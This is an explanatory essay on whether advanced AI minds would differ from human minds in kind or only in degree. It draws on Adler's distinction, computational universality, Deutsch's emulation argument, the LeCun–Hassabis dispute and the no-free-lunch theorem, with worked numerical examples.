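# Whether humans and advanced AI differ in kind or only in degree

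## The question and the concepts it needs

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an advanced artificial intelligence would differ from a human mind in kind or only in degree. The disagreement is clearest when we ask whether an AI could work out an explanation of some fact of physics that a willing human could never follow, even with unlimited time and notebooks, a patient teacher and whatever computers would help.

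A mind's reach is the set of things it could come to think or understand, however long it took. If advanced AI differs from humans in kind, its reach extends past theirs. If the difference is only in degree, the AI just gets sooner, or with less trouble, to thoughts that people could also have. People who think the difference is in degree sometimes compare minds to vehicles, since a bicycle and a car can reach the same places. Some who think it is in kind argue for cognitive closure, the condition of a mind whose makeup permanently prevents it from understanding certain truths.

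Whether humans and advanced AI differ in kind is a separate question from whether AI will outperform people or be dangerous. A difference in degree could be enough for either. If a system had only thoughts a human could follow, but had them ten thousand times faster, an hour of its work would match about five years of a full-time human job, and it would outperform people in almost any competition that mattered. People can also be harmed by methods they understand, as when a burglar picks a lock. Harm depends on what a system does, what it has access to and how many copies of it are running, none of which requires a thought beyond human reach. An AI might also grasp something in a remote area of geometry that no human could, without threatening anybody.

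The word "superintelligence" belongs with the question about performance. It means a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual domain. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017) uses a stricter definition that requires superiority in all domains. He infers that a superintelligence would also be better than people at AI research, and so might improve its own successors. Both definitions compare results, and speed and memory alone might be enough to meet them. Even a working superintelligence would therefore not settle whether a machine could think anything that people cannot.

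Existing AI systems already make the question practical. In December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians now try to follow proofs that no human found. The systems still fall short of superintelligence because they do some ordinary work worse than skilled people.

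### Degree and kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler developed the most useful vocabulary for this question in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book based on lectures at the University of Chicago. Adler asked how human beings differ from everything else on earth, including computers, though he gave most of his attention to animals. In *The Question About Man*, a reprint of the opening chapter, Adler (2002) complained that people constantly use the words "degree" and "kind" but seldom understand them. He also called the problem a "mixed question", because scientists have to supply the evidence, but someone must first work out the possible answers and what would count in favour of each.

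Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. *Intellect* (Adler 2020), a reprint of a text from some twenty years after the book, gives the example of two airport runways, one longer than the other. An intermediate is always possible between two such things, in this case a runway of middling length. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. A triangle has angles and a circle has none, and no intermediate is possible between having angles and having none.

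That test about intermediates guards against mistaking a gap between existing minds for a difference in kind, which is easy to do with AI. In the lecture *The continuity of nature*, Adler (1966) described a rainbow with black bars laid across it. The colours on either side of a bar look like separate kinds, but removing the bar shows the gradation between them. Adler called such differences in kind merely apparent. An AI far above the best human mathematician, with nothing in between, might look like a different kind of thinker for the same reason. The test is whether intermediates are possible, and their absence among present minds is weak evidence that they are not.

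Real differences in kind come in two sorts, and most of the argument about AI depends on telling them apart. Adler called a difference in kind superficial when an underlying difference in degree explains it. Ice and water differ in this way. People can walk on ice but not on water, yet both are made of the same molecules. As water cools, the motion of its molecules changes gradually until it passes a threshold at which the liquid turns rigid.

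The philosopher Judith Economos, then at the RAND Corporation, put the definition into symbols a year after the book came out. In the version that Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, gave, there is a graded property $P$, a threshold $N$ and an ability $Q$. One thing, $x$, has the ability and the other, $y$, lacks it, and the reason is that

$$P(x) \ge N > P(y).$$

Here, "the reason" means that the threshold must explain the ability completely. If having enough of $P$ is only one of the things $x$ needs, the difference may not be superficial.

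Computing has many superficial differences in kind. Yampolskiy mentions the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow for live speech recognition. A sped-up 286 can do it. To an observer, one machine could take dictation and the other couldn't, but they would differ only in the number of steps they run per second.

A difference in kind is radical when no such threshold explains it, because one thing has something that the other lacks altogether. For example, a lamp can never pick up a broadcast, however bright it gets, because it has no receiver. The example is only rough, since a lamp and a radio consist of much the same materials in different amounts and arrangements. Adler was fairly confident that somebody could find an underlying difference in degree in any example from physical nature or from living things below the human level, and so declined to give one.

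This is a real weakness in the concept, and Economos raised two worries about it. The first is that, read literally, the definition makes every object radically different from every other, because each one alone has the property of being in its own place at its own time. Economos thought that restricting which properties count would probably fix this. The second worry, which is harder to resolve, is that radical differences may depend on the level at which someone chooses to describe things. For example, a cup of water has a temperature and a single molecule does not, but only because physicists do not define temperature for single molecules. For minds, the first worry is manageable because the only properties that matter are abilities to think or understand something, and whatever one mind has and the other lacks must help to explain such an ability. The second worry remains, and anyone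 who claims that an AI differs radically from a human needs to explain what the missing thing is and why more of what humans already have could not substitute for it.

In the lecture *Man and machine*, Adler (1966) considered something immaterial as the missing thing, though in his comparison humans would have it and other animals would lack it. On his account, humans differ radically from other animals if conceptual thought requires something immaterial as well as the brain, and only superficially if the brain is sufficient. The definition itself does not require anything immaterial, and a physical mechanism absent from human brains would also satisfy it.

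Adler (2007), in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (the reprint of a lecture from August 1967), proposed using Alan Turing's imitation game as a test. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the person. If a machine did so well that the interrogator could only guess, Adler would accept that matter can think and that humans differ from the rest of nature only superficially in kind. Repeated failure would only make the opposite more probable. The test looks for something that people have and machines lack, so even a machine that passed easily would not answer the question here, which is whether a machine could have something that people lack.

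### Automata, Turing machines and universal machines

The argument that humans and advanced AI differ only in degree depends on the term "universal", which has an exact meaning in the theory of computation. The simplest way to explain that meaning is to start with a machine that is not universal.

A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string of symbols from left to right, one at a time, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and the symbol it reads. Its state at the end of the string gives the answer, yes or no. It cannot write anything down, so its current state is its only record of what it has read.

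A finite automaton cannot correctly check whether the brackets balance in every string. The string (())() balances, for example, and the string (() does not. The automaton has to keep track of how many brackets are still open, and it has too few states to do this for every string. Suppose it has ten states and is given the eleven strings made of zero to ten opening brackets. At least two of these strings must leave it in the same state. Say they are the strings of four and seven opening brackets. If four closing brackets are then added to each, the automaton must give the same verdict on both, because it reads the same symbols from the same state. But the first string now balances and the second still has three open brackets, so the automaton is wrong about one of them. An automaton with a million states would fail in the same way on more deeply nested strings.

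A Turing machine avoids this limit. Turing described the device in a paper of 1936–7, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* presents it as a simple abstract device for investigating the extent and limits of computation. It too has a fixed number of states, but it also has an unlimited tape, divided into squares, on which it can read, write and move in both directions. To check brackets, it moves right until it meets a closing bracket, crosses it out, goes back left to the nearest uncrossed opening bracket, crosses that out too, and starts again. If a closing bracket has no partner to its left, the answer is no. Once no closing brackets remain, the machine checks the tape for a leftover opening bracket. If it finds one, the answer is no, and otherwise yes. A handful of states is enough for strings of every length because the machine records its progress on the tape.

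This machine only checks brackets. Turing also discovered that a single machine can do the work of all the others. Its tape holds the full table of another Turing machine's rules, next to the input that the other machine would have received. This universal machine looks up what the other one would do in its current state with its current symbol, does it, notes the new state, and looks up the next step. Computer scientists call this emulation. It made switching a computer between tasks much easier. Copeland and Proudfoot recount in *Alan Turing* that the operators of the earliest big electronic computers, the British Colossus of 1944 and the American ENIAC of 1945, had to re-route cables by hand and set switches before each new task. On a modern computer, the user switches tasks by opening a different program.

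A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the program and enough time and memory, but it cannot solve every problem. Turing found a well-defined problem that no Turing machine can solve, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever stop (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020, *Are people smarter than machines?*).

The definition includes the words "given enough time and memory", and no physical object has unlimited amounts of either. Maguire and colleagues point out that engineers build machines with finite memory and finite precision, and that nobody can be sure a real machine will go on computing forever without a mistake. Strictly speaking, a laptop with a fixed amount of memory and nothing attached to it is a finite automaton. Its $n$ bits of memory have $2^n$ possible contents, which for eight gigabytes is a number about 20 billion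 digits long. The argument about brackets still applies, so some nesting is too deep for the laptop, but that nesting is deeper than anyone will ever type.

Brains are finite too. They have a limited number of cells, they make mistakes, and they die. Most people who try to check a long string of brackets in their heads soon lose count. With pencil and paper they can keep going, because the paper serves as the tape. In a 1948 remark that Maguire and colleagues quote, Turing made the same observation that a person with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows the rules is in effect a universal machine. Yampolskiy similarly equates human intelligence with a universal Turing machine, on the more extreme condition that the human has infinite computational resources.

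So a person and a computer can both count as universal, provided each has enough time and memory. Enough may mean another minute and a scrap of paper, or it may mean more years than the sun has left and more paper than the earth could supply. Resource limits are bounds that come from finite time, memory, energy or accuracy, not from the type of machine. The human at the beginning, with endless years and notebooks, was assumed to be free of most of them. Nobody alive is, and if following an explanation would take a billion years, it becomes hard to say what "could follow it" still means.

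## The car-and-bicycle argument, step by step

The argument that advanced AI would differ from humans only in degree has a simple version about vehicles. People who make it accept that humans are slow, forgetful and mortal, and treat these failings as the mental equivalent of a small engine. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. A vehicle is universal on a road network if it can reach every place on that network.
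2. A car and a bicycle are both universal on the ordinary road network.
3. As far as travel is concerned, the car and the bicycle therefore differ only in energy supply and power.
4. Human minds and AI minds are universal in the same sense, because each can reach every thought that the other can.
5. As far as thinking is concerned, human minds and AI minds therefore differ only in degree.

Places stand for thoughts, and roads for the chains of reasoning that lead to them. One place might be the knowledge that there is no largest prime number, and the road there is short. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so the list is missing at least one prime. Anyone who follows those steps has reached that place. The engine stands for computing speed, meaning how many such steps a mind completes per second. The tank stands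 for energy and memory, which limit how far a mind can go before it has to eat, recharge or write something down.

Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning at Cambridge, has figures that complicate the intuitive pairing of the human with the bicycle and the AI with the car. In the talk *The Atomic Human and Africa's Digital Future* (2025), Lawrence estimates that a human brain does far more computing than a typical computer. But people communicate at only about 100 bits per second, ten million times more slowly than a wired network. Lawrence compares human conversation to driving a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels. The computing estimate is for one ordinary computer, and a large AI system runs on thousands of much faster chips, so the AI may still do more computing than the brain. Either way, bits per second are a quantity, so these figures don't undermine the argument.

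Step 3 needs the words "as far as travel is concerned". A car has a roof and a bicycle doesn't, which is a difference in kind on Adler's definition, but the roof has no effect on where the car can go. Step 5 needs the same restriction. If premise 4 is true, each mind could reach any thought the other could, but the two might still differ in other ways. For instance, an AI might have no feelings. Whether a lack of feelings matters, or whether energy supply matters to what a mind is, depends on what a difference in kind requires.

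The argument depends almost entirely on premise 4, and the vehicles provide no evidence for it. They show that two things can be very unequal and still have the same reach, but we have to study minds to learn whether that is true of a human and an AI.

Premise 4 has prominent supporters. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended something close to it in a public argument with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis wrote that human brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines, and that in theory a system with that sort of architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The physicist David Deutsch also uses the theory of computation to argue for a similar premise.

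### Hall's two animals

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall reached the same conclusion with a different analogy. A small animal eats in nibbles and a large one in gulps, but given time the small one could have eaten all the same food. Hall concluded that if human intelligence is universal, machines may become faster than people and have more capacity, but "they will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively".

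Hall's two animals are the same animal at two ages. Hall was suggesting that a mind made of software might grow by writing more software for itself, much as a young reptile grows. This makes the image weaker than the car and bicycle in one respect. An animal keeps the same kind of stomach as it grows, so the small one can clearly digest what the large one eats. But a car and a bicycle have different designs, as do a brain and a computer, so it is at least an open question whether one can go wherever the other goes.

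The image makes some other conditions easier to see. The food must not spoil before the small animal gets to it, and the animal has to live long enough to finish. The food also has to break under small bites. A thousand weak bites may not crack a hard nut that one strong bite would.

Hall also used "universal" differently, to describe a mind that can keep improving itself without limit. Hall's main evidence that humans qualify is the scientific community. Individuals take in information slowly, age and die, but science as a whole has no apparent limit on what it can learn. Hall was less sure about individuals, and thought the average person might fall just short of universality. People like Newton and Einstein are generally believed to have seen things that ordinary people could not have seen however long they took. If that is right, premise 4 may hold for humanity as a whole but not for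 most individuals.

### A journey with numbers

Suppose a town is 1,000 km away by road. A cyclist at 20 km/h can get there in 50 hours of riding, and a driver at 100 km/h can get there in 10. If they have only 24 hours, the cyclist can cover at most 480 km, even without sleeping, so the town is out of range. The driver can cover 2,400 km. On a flat plain with roads in every direction, the driver could reach 25 times as much area as the cyclist in that time. The bicycle has not changed, and with a long enough deadline the cyclist could still reach the town.

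*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that human intelligence is universal, partly because people cannot play chess as well as the best programs within the game's time limits. LeCun attributes this to speed and memory, since exploring the tree of possible moves takes a lot of both. If a program examines 100 million positions a second, a person checking one position a second would need more than three years to get through one second of its work. Chess is therefore good evidence that people have limited speed and memory, but poor evidence against premise 4, because someone with unlimited years and paper could go through the program's calculation by hand.

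A shortage of power can also put a place out of reach when there is no deadline. Suppose the cyclist has to haul a load of 1,000 kg up a road with a 10% slope. The rider and bicycle add 90 kg, which makes 1,090 kg in all, and the rider puts out a steady 150 watts. Ignoring friction, the speed is the power divided by the part of the weight that pulls back down the slope:

$$v = \frac{P}{mg\sin\theta} = \frac{150\ \text{W}}{1090\ \text{kg} \times 9.8\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 0.0995} \approx 0.14\ \text{m/s}$$

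That is about 0.5 km/h, roughly a tenth of walking pace and too slow to balance. A lower gear would make the pedals easier to turn but would add no power. The rider would fall off near the bottom, and another week to try would not help. Without the load, the same rider would climb at about 6 km/h. A 1,500 kg car with 50 kilowatts at its wheels would take the load up at just over 70 km/h.

So a difference in power has become a difference in what the two can do, which looks like Adler's superficial difference in kind. If staying upright takes 4 km/h, the cyclist needs about 1,200 watts, and a motor of that size would get the load to the top. A third wheel would also work, because a tricycle stays upright at 0.5 km/h and its rider could reach the top on the original 150 watts. The shortage of power explains the failure only because the bicycle has two wheels. One person can therefore see the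 failure as a lack of power and another as a lack of the right part, which is Economos's worry about levels of description again.

The cyclist could also carry the load in fifty trips of 20 kg each. That would work for gravel but not for a piano. A long proof is like gravel if a person can check it line by line and keep the results on paper. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI with a larger working memory might learn abstractions too large to fit in a human brain, which would be more like pianos. Whether such abstractions exist, and whether tools would help people understand them, affects when having less speed and memory amounts to a limit.

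The loaded hill also shows that step 5 allows more than it seems to. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists three forms of superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: one that works like a faster human, one that works like a group of humans, and one that does things humans cannot do. Someone who accepts the vehicle argument can easily accept the first two, which correspond to a fast car and a fleet of bicycles. They may think the argument rules out the third, but enough extra power can produce it. If the argument works, it rules out only a radical difference in kind.

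Even when the two minds have the same reach, the gap between them can be enormous. Hall imagined human-level AI software running on hardware 1,000 times as fast. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall found it hard not to think of such a mind as strictly more powerful than a human one, although extra speed does not change what a computer can ultimately do. One reply to DragonGod's *Why do people think humans are stupid*, another LessWrong post, mentions a medieval lord who faces someone with gunpowder and doesn't understand what is happening. The lord could presumably have learned the chemistry, but not in time.

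A gap in results is also a poor guide to whether two thinkers have the same design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, describes a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can do a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank. Grace uses the example to argue that the similarity of human brains does not mean AI will pass quickly from the level of the least intelligent human to that of the most intelligent, but it also applies here. If an AI system settles in a few days a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades, we cannot tell from its speed whether it has a better version of a familiar design or a different design.

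### A place across the sea

If we add an island with no bridge, neither the car nor the bicycle can reach it, however long the journey or powerful the engine, but a boat can. Premise 2 is still true, because the island was never on the road network. "Universal" always means universal on some network, and a traveller who has only seen roads might easily mistake the road network for the whole world.

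Another commenter replying to DragonGod makes the same point about numbers. Some numeral systems are universal for whole numbers, meaning that they can express any whole number, but they cannot necessarily express a half. Mathematicians have since extended the number system many times, and the commenter adds that nobody knows what an ultimately universal system would be.

LeCun's best argument against Hassabis is of this type. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes LeCun as saying that people are general in all the problems they can imagine, but that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". If so, people would feel universal whether or not they were. Hall had considered a similar objection, that many people feel they could learn anything given enough time and attention, but would not notice the things they are unable to think about.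 Hall answered that people cannot visualise four-dimensional objects, but have found ways to represent them, predict their properties and get better at it with practice. This is a fair answer for four dimensions, and it shows that a gap in human intuition need not be permanent. But every example of this sort is a problem that people have already found a way to think about, so no number of them could show that there are no problems beyond human reach.

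LeCun has another, weaker argument. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, LeCun conceded that the brain is in theory Turing complete, another term for universal, but added that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. The arithmetic supports this. There are $2^{2^n}$ ways to assign a yes or a no to every string of $n$ bits, and for ten bits that number has 309 digits. But the same arithmetic applies to any finite machine, including an AI, so it leaves open whether an AI can represent any functions that the brain cannot.

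In another talk, *The Atomic Human* (2026), Lawrence also uses a vehicle comparison, but to argue that artificial general intelligence makes no more sense than an "artificial general vehicle", because no single vehicle is best for every journey. Lawrence's own folding bicycle is very flexible but can't get to the USA. This combines two objections: no vehicle is best for every journey, and some vehicles can't make some journeys at all. The first doesn't affect the argument about reach, because a bicycle may beat a car through a crowded city and lose to it on the open road, but both arrive. The second does, because the USA is another island. An amphibious car would probably be worse than an ordinary car on land and worse than a boat at sea, but it would still reach more places than either.

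### What has to be true of minds

The argument succeeds only if human and AI minds share one network, and not all brains seem to share one. Hall wrote that chimpanzees would never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it, because there is a clear ceiling on the concepts they can form. DragonGod accepts that humans can solve problems that chimpanzees never will, but thinks that this happened once and will not happen again. On this view, humans have already made the jump to universal learning and there is nothing higher to jump to. An AI might do in a reasonable time what would take human mathematicians centuries, but it would not solve problems that people could never solve. A commenter asked which part of this a chimpanzee looking at an ant could not also have argued. The question shows that a mind's confidence that nothing lies beyond its own network is weak evidence,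 though it does not show that there is another jump ahead. The better test is to look for particular thoughts that human minds might be unable to have, and for reasons why they would be unable to have them.

Both minds must also be universal on the network they share. If that network is computation, this depends on whether a brain can run any computation that an AI can. If it is thought, this depends on whether being able to compute anything means being able to understand anything, and a person can follow every rule in a calculation without knowing what it is about. Differences between people raise another problem. One of DragonGod's critics asked whether a human with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then one with 80, then 90, and where exactly the change happens. If universality is all or nothing, there should be a boundary somewhere. If it is a matter of degree, some future mind might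 be more universal than the cleverest human. A defender could reply that gradual changes can have sharp thresholds, as when water freezes, so there may well be a boundary that no one has found. That would preserve the idea of universality, but the people below the boundary would still be a problem for premise 4.

Finally, the traveller has to live long enough to finish the journey. A cyclist can complete a 50-hour ride over a few days. But at one step per second, a person would need about 32,000 years to work through a chain of reasoning with a trillion steps, while a computer that did a billion steps per second would finish in under 17 minutes. People could get past the limit of a single lifetime by working in relay, as the scientific community that impressed Hall does. But each person would see only their own part, and the last would reach the conclusion without having seen most of the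 reasoning. Somebody would have to find a shorter chain of reasoning before any one person could follow all of it.

Hall and Yampolskiy reach different conclusions about whether humans could complete such a journey. Hall concluded that people could in theory understand anything that any other universal learner could, "given world enough and time". Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that people, who lack infinite time, will in practice fail to comprehend some of the explanations that superintelligent machines produce. Both can be right, because Hall's claim assumes unlimited time and Yampolskiy's is about people with finite lives. How much the two claims differ depends on when having less speed and memory amounts to a limit, and on whether tools can remove it.

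## Whether a brain can run any computation an AI can

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues from the theory of computation that human minds can reach every thought an AI can. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, was answering the worry that AIs might become so good at thinking that people would be like insects to them. The argument takes up two sentences of the essay. In steps, it goes like this:

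1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer that has a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other computer.
3. Human brains have such a set.
4. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AI can, apart from limits of speed and memory.

A set of elementary operations is universal if you can carry out every other computation by combining them. A single operation, such as NAND, can be enough. NAND takes two yes-or-no inputs and gives "no" only when both are "yes". If you feed it the same input twice, it gives the opposite of that input. Engineers could build a whole processor from NAND operations alone. A brain cell that fires steadily unless two other cells inhibit it at once also performs NAND, so it is plausible that a brain can run any computation an AI can.

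In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch describes brains as Turing-complete hardware that can run any program, within practical limits. He notes that two people who will be dead in a hundred years can have only so many conversations, and that nobody could solve a large enough travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. Deutsch thinks that all such limits come down to speed and memory, and that technology can extend both in people as well as in machines.

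One objection is that another thinker might have specialised hardware that we lack. Deutsch attributes a version of this to the astronomer Martin Rees, who believes that extraterrestrials might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that we could not, just as we grasp quantum mechanics and apes do not. Deutsch replied that a specialised part of a brain affects the rest by sending electrical signals and altering the levels of chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and chemicals could replace it. This works well for someone born without a part that other people have, because the rest of the brain is ready to use its signals. But a brain might have no use for signals from a part that no human has ever had, so the reply is weaker in that case.

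### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The step from thinking to computation rests on a modern variant of the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis is about methods that people can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls a method "effective" if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions and, when followed without mistakes, produces its result in a finite number of steps. A human must also be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every such method. Yampolskiy notes that people still debate whether the thesis can be proved. A proof is difficult because it needs exact concepts, and "a method a person can follow" is an informal one.

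This original thesis does not cover brains, because brain cells do not follow written instructions. Deutsch's argument needs the physical form of the thesis, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes. He proposed a version of it as a principle of physics in the 1985 paper that introduced universal quantum computers. If this is true, a computer can simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical object. The physical form is a claim about nature, so finding a process that no Turing machine could simulate would refute it, but nobody has found one.

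Deutsch's argument doesn't need the physical thesis to cover present AI systems. They run on digital chips, so everything they do is computation by construction, whatever the rest of physics is like. The thesis matters for the opposite question, whether a computer could do everything a brain does, and for AIs that might one day run on other kinds of hardware, such as quantum computers. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer with $n$ quantum bits, but in general it has to keep track of $2^n$ numbers, which is about a quadrillion for 50 quantum bits. The simulation is extremely slow, but it gets the same answers, so the argument would also apply to a quantum AI.

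The physical thesis is also weaker than Deutsch's premise that thinking is computation. A computer that simulates a storm does not get wet, but one that simulates an adding machine really does add. Deutsch's premise requires simulated thinking to be real thinking, just as simulated adding is real adding. Whether it is depends on what understanding involves, because Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that can create understanding.

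### Emulation by hand

The human in Turing's picture, with paper, pencil and a list of rules, can emulate an AI without any theory of the brain. A language model turns the text so far into lists of numbers. It puts these through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a score for each word that might come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that its training has fixed. A small piece of the work might have the inputs 2, 1 and 3 and the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2. The person calculates

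$$2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) + 3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

and writes down the total, or zero if the total is negative. That number becomes an input to the next stage. Someone who remembers school arithmetic and has never heard of AI could do this, and the other operations in a language model are not much harder to follow.

A large model might need a trillion arithmetic steps to produce one word, which would take a person about 31,700 years at one step per second. A 1,000-word reply would take nearly 32 million years, and one step per second is optimistic for anyone multiplying long decimals. If the model has 500 billion weights and a sheet of paper holds 500 of them, they would fill a billion sheets, a stack about 100 km high.

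If all eight billion people alive shared the arithmetic perfectly, they would finish a word in about two minutes and the whole reply in about 35 hours. They couldn't share it perfectly, because each stage of the calculation needs results from the stage before, and passing the numbers around would take far longer than the arithmetic. But people lack only the speed and memory for the calculation, as Deutsch's argument predicts.

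A more serious objection is that people make too many mistakes. Someone who gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. For 10,000 steps the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and for a trillion it is almost zero. Bookkeepers enter each sum twice to catch mistakes, and still spend hours looking for them. On this view, a person is not even approximately a universal computer, because errors would ruin the emulation long before it produced its first word.

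The standard reply is that redundancy can correct errors. Suppose people get one step in twenty wrong, so that their error rate $p$ is 0.05. If three people do each step separately and go with the majority, the group goes wrong only when at least two of them do, and the chance of that is at most

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.007.$$

So three careless people working together make about one-seventh as many errors as one. With 41 people on each step, the chance of any wrong result in a trillion steps falls to about 1 in 20,000. One person could also do every step 41 times, but producing one word would then take 1.3 million years.

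The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If everyone misreads an instruction in the same way, voting will not help, though doing the sum by a second method might. The people who count the votes can also make mistakes, but John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a machine made of unreliable parts, including its vote-counters, can still be reliable if each part's error rate is low enough. So the reply succeeds, because people can make up for their inaccuracy by taking more time. Most mistakes in a language model's arithmetic would do little harm anyway, since engineers routinely round its weights to a few digits to save memory.

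### How little universality explains

Extremely simple systems are universal, so universality does not make human intelligence special. Rule 110 starts with a row of black and white squares and repeatedly produces a new row from the previous one. A white square turns black if the square to its right is black. A black square turns white only if both its neighbours are black. All other squares keep their colour. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, meaning that if the first row encodes the right program and data, the later rows will carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

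Ants cause more trouble for Deutsch's argument. An ant's brain has about 250,000 cells, which excite and inhibit one another much as ours do. If such cells provide a universal set of operations, then the same argument, with "ants" in place of "human brains" and "humans" in place of "an AI", proves that ants can think anything people can, apart from limits of speed and memory. This may be true in a sense, since a sufficiently enlarged and rewired ant brain could presumably run a human mind. But it would not reassure someone who worries that AIs will be to us as we are to ants.

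Deutsch told Patel that somebody could in principle program an ape with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has much less memory than a person, but Deutsch thinks that people use only part of theirs at any one time. If he is right, humans differ from apes mostly in the program their brains run. Yampolskiy likewise suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess after thousands of years of training, though he calls this speculation until someone can experiment on an accurate simulation of a dog.

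But then universal hardware does not rule out an AI whose program is better than ours in the way ours is better than an ape's. Deutsch needs a separate argument to rule that out, and he offers one about explanation.

A person can read a new program and follow it, whereas an ape would need surgery to run one. Given the AI's weights and instructions, a person could start on the first sum immediately. No other animal can do this, and it supports the emulation argument more strongly than a count of suitable brain cells would.

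Following a program is still much easier than finding the right one. A monkey given a universal computer of unlimited speed would have no idea how to use it to get bananas. A person with the same computer might soon solve some hard problems in mathematics. But they could solve only the problems for which they could think of a program, so the limits of their own mind would still matter a great deal.

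With unlimited time, the person could try every program. To avoid getting stuck on one that never stops, they would run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, until any given program got its turn. However, there are roughly $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, a length of only about two lines of text. The person would also have to recognise the right program when it came up. A computer can check a proof mechanically, but Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, thinks there is no such test for a good explanation. Deutsch describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through a space of ideas too large for anyone to go through completely, during which the searcher's aims also change. On that account, two minds that can run the same programs could still differ greatly in which ones they find.

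### LeCun, Hassabis and the no-free-lunch theorem

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 was partly about how much universality matters. LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is specialised and its generality is an illusion. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reported. In response to LeCun's example of chess, Hassabis found it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

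The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the term universal intelligence for the ability to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used general intelligence to mean only the ability to learn any computable task with enough time, memory and data. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes a similar view that general intelligence does not require mastery of everything, because no individual person has that.

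Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the sort of problem it learns from. The reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, which is that no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Both sides accept this theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version of it in 1997.

A small example shows why. Suppose mushrooms are either tall or short and either spotted or plain, which makes four types. Each type is either edible or poisonous, so there are 16 possible worlds. A learner finds out about three of the types and has to guess the fourth. An optimist always guesses "edible" and a pessimist always guesses "poisonous". Whatever the first three types turn out to be, exactly two worlds fit the evidence, and the fourth type is edible in one and poisonous in the other. Each learner is therefore right in 8 worlds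 out of 16. The same is true of any rule $A$ for guessing, however clever:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{f} \text{score}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $f$ runs over the 16 worlds, and the score is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

The theorem gives every possible world the same weight, including those in which nothing resembles anything else. In our world, similar mushrooms tend to have similar effects, and a learner who assumes this will do better than one who doesn't. So every successful learner has to favour some patterns over others, and LeCun is right to call that specialisation. But the theorem is about guessing from incomplete evidence. A learner who has found out about all four types has nothing left to guess, and Hassabis's claim was about learners with enough data. The theorem also gives no reason to think that humans and AIs must favour different patterns, since both have to deal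 with the same world.

In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun concludes that there can never be a completely general intelligence, because any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. The word "efficiently" makes this a claim about resources, which is compatible with a system learning the other tasks inefficiently.

LeCun's point that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions is most vivid when applied to the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the number of possible yes-or-no rules for recognising something in their signals is

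$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}.$$

Suppose that a brain can store $10^{15}$ bits, roughly one for each connection between its cells. Then it has at most $2^{10^{15}}$ possible states, so it can hold at most that many different rules. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for the total number of rules has 301,030, so a brain can hold only a tiny fraction of them. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores only $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it can hold an even smaller fraction.

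Nearly all the missing rules have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list its answer for every input, and there isn't enough matter in the universe to write the list. Anyone with a pencil can follow a rule that has a short description, such as "say yes if more than half the fibres are on". LeCun replies that what counts as a pattern may depend on who is looking. Physicists give the pressure and temperature of a gas and treat the rest of its molecules' motion as heat. LeCun thinks those motions could have strong structure that we are not wired to perceive.

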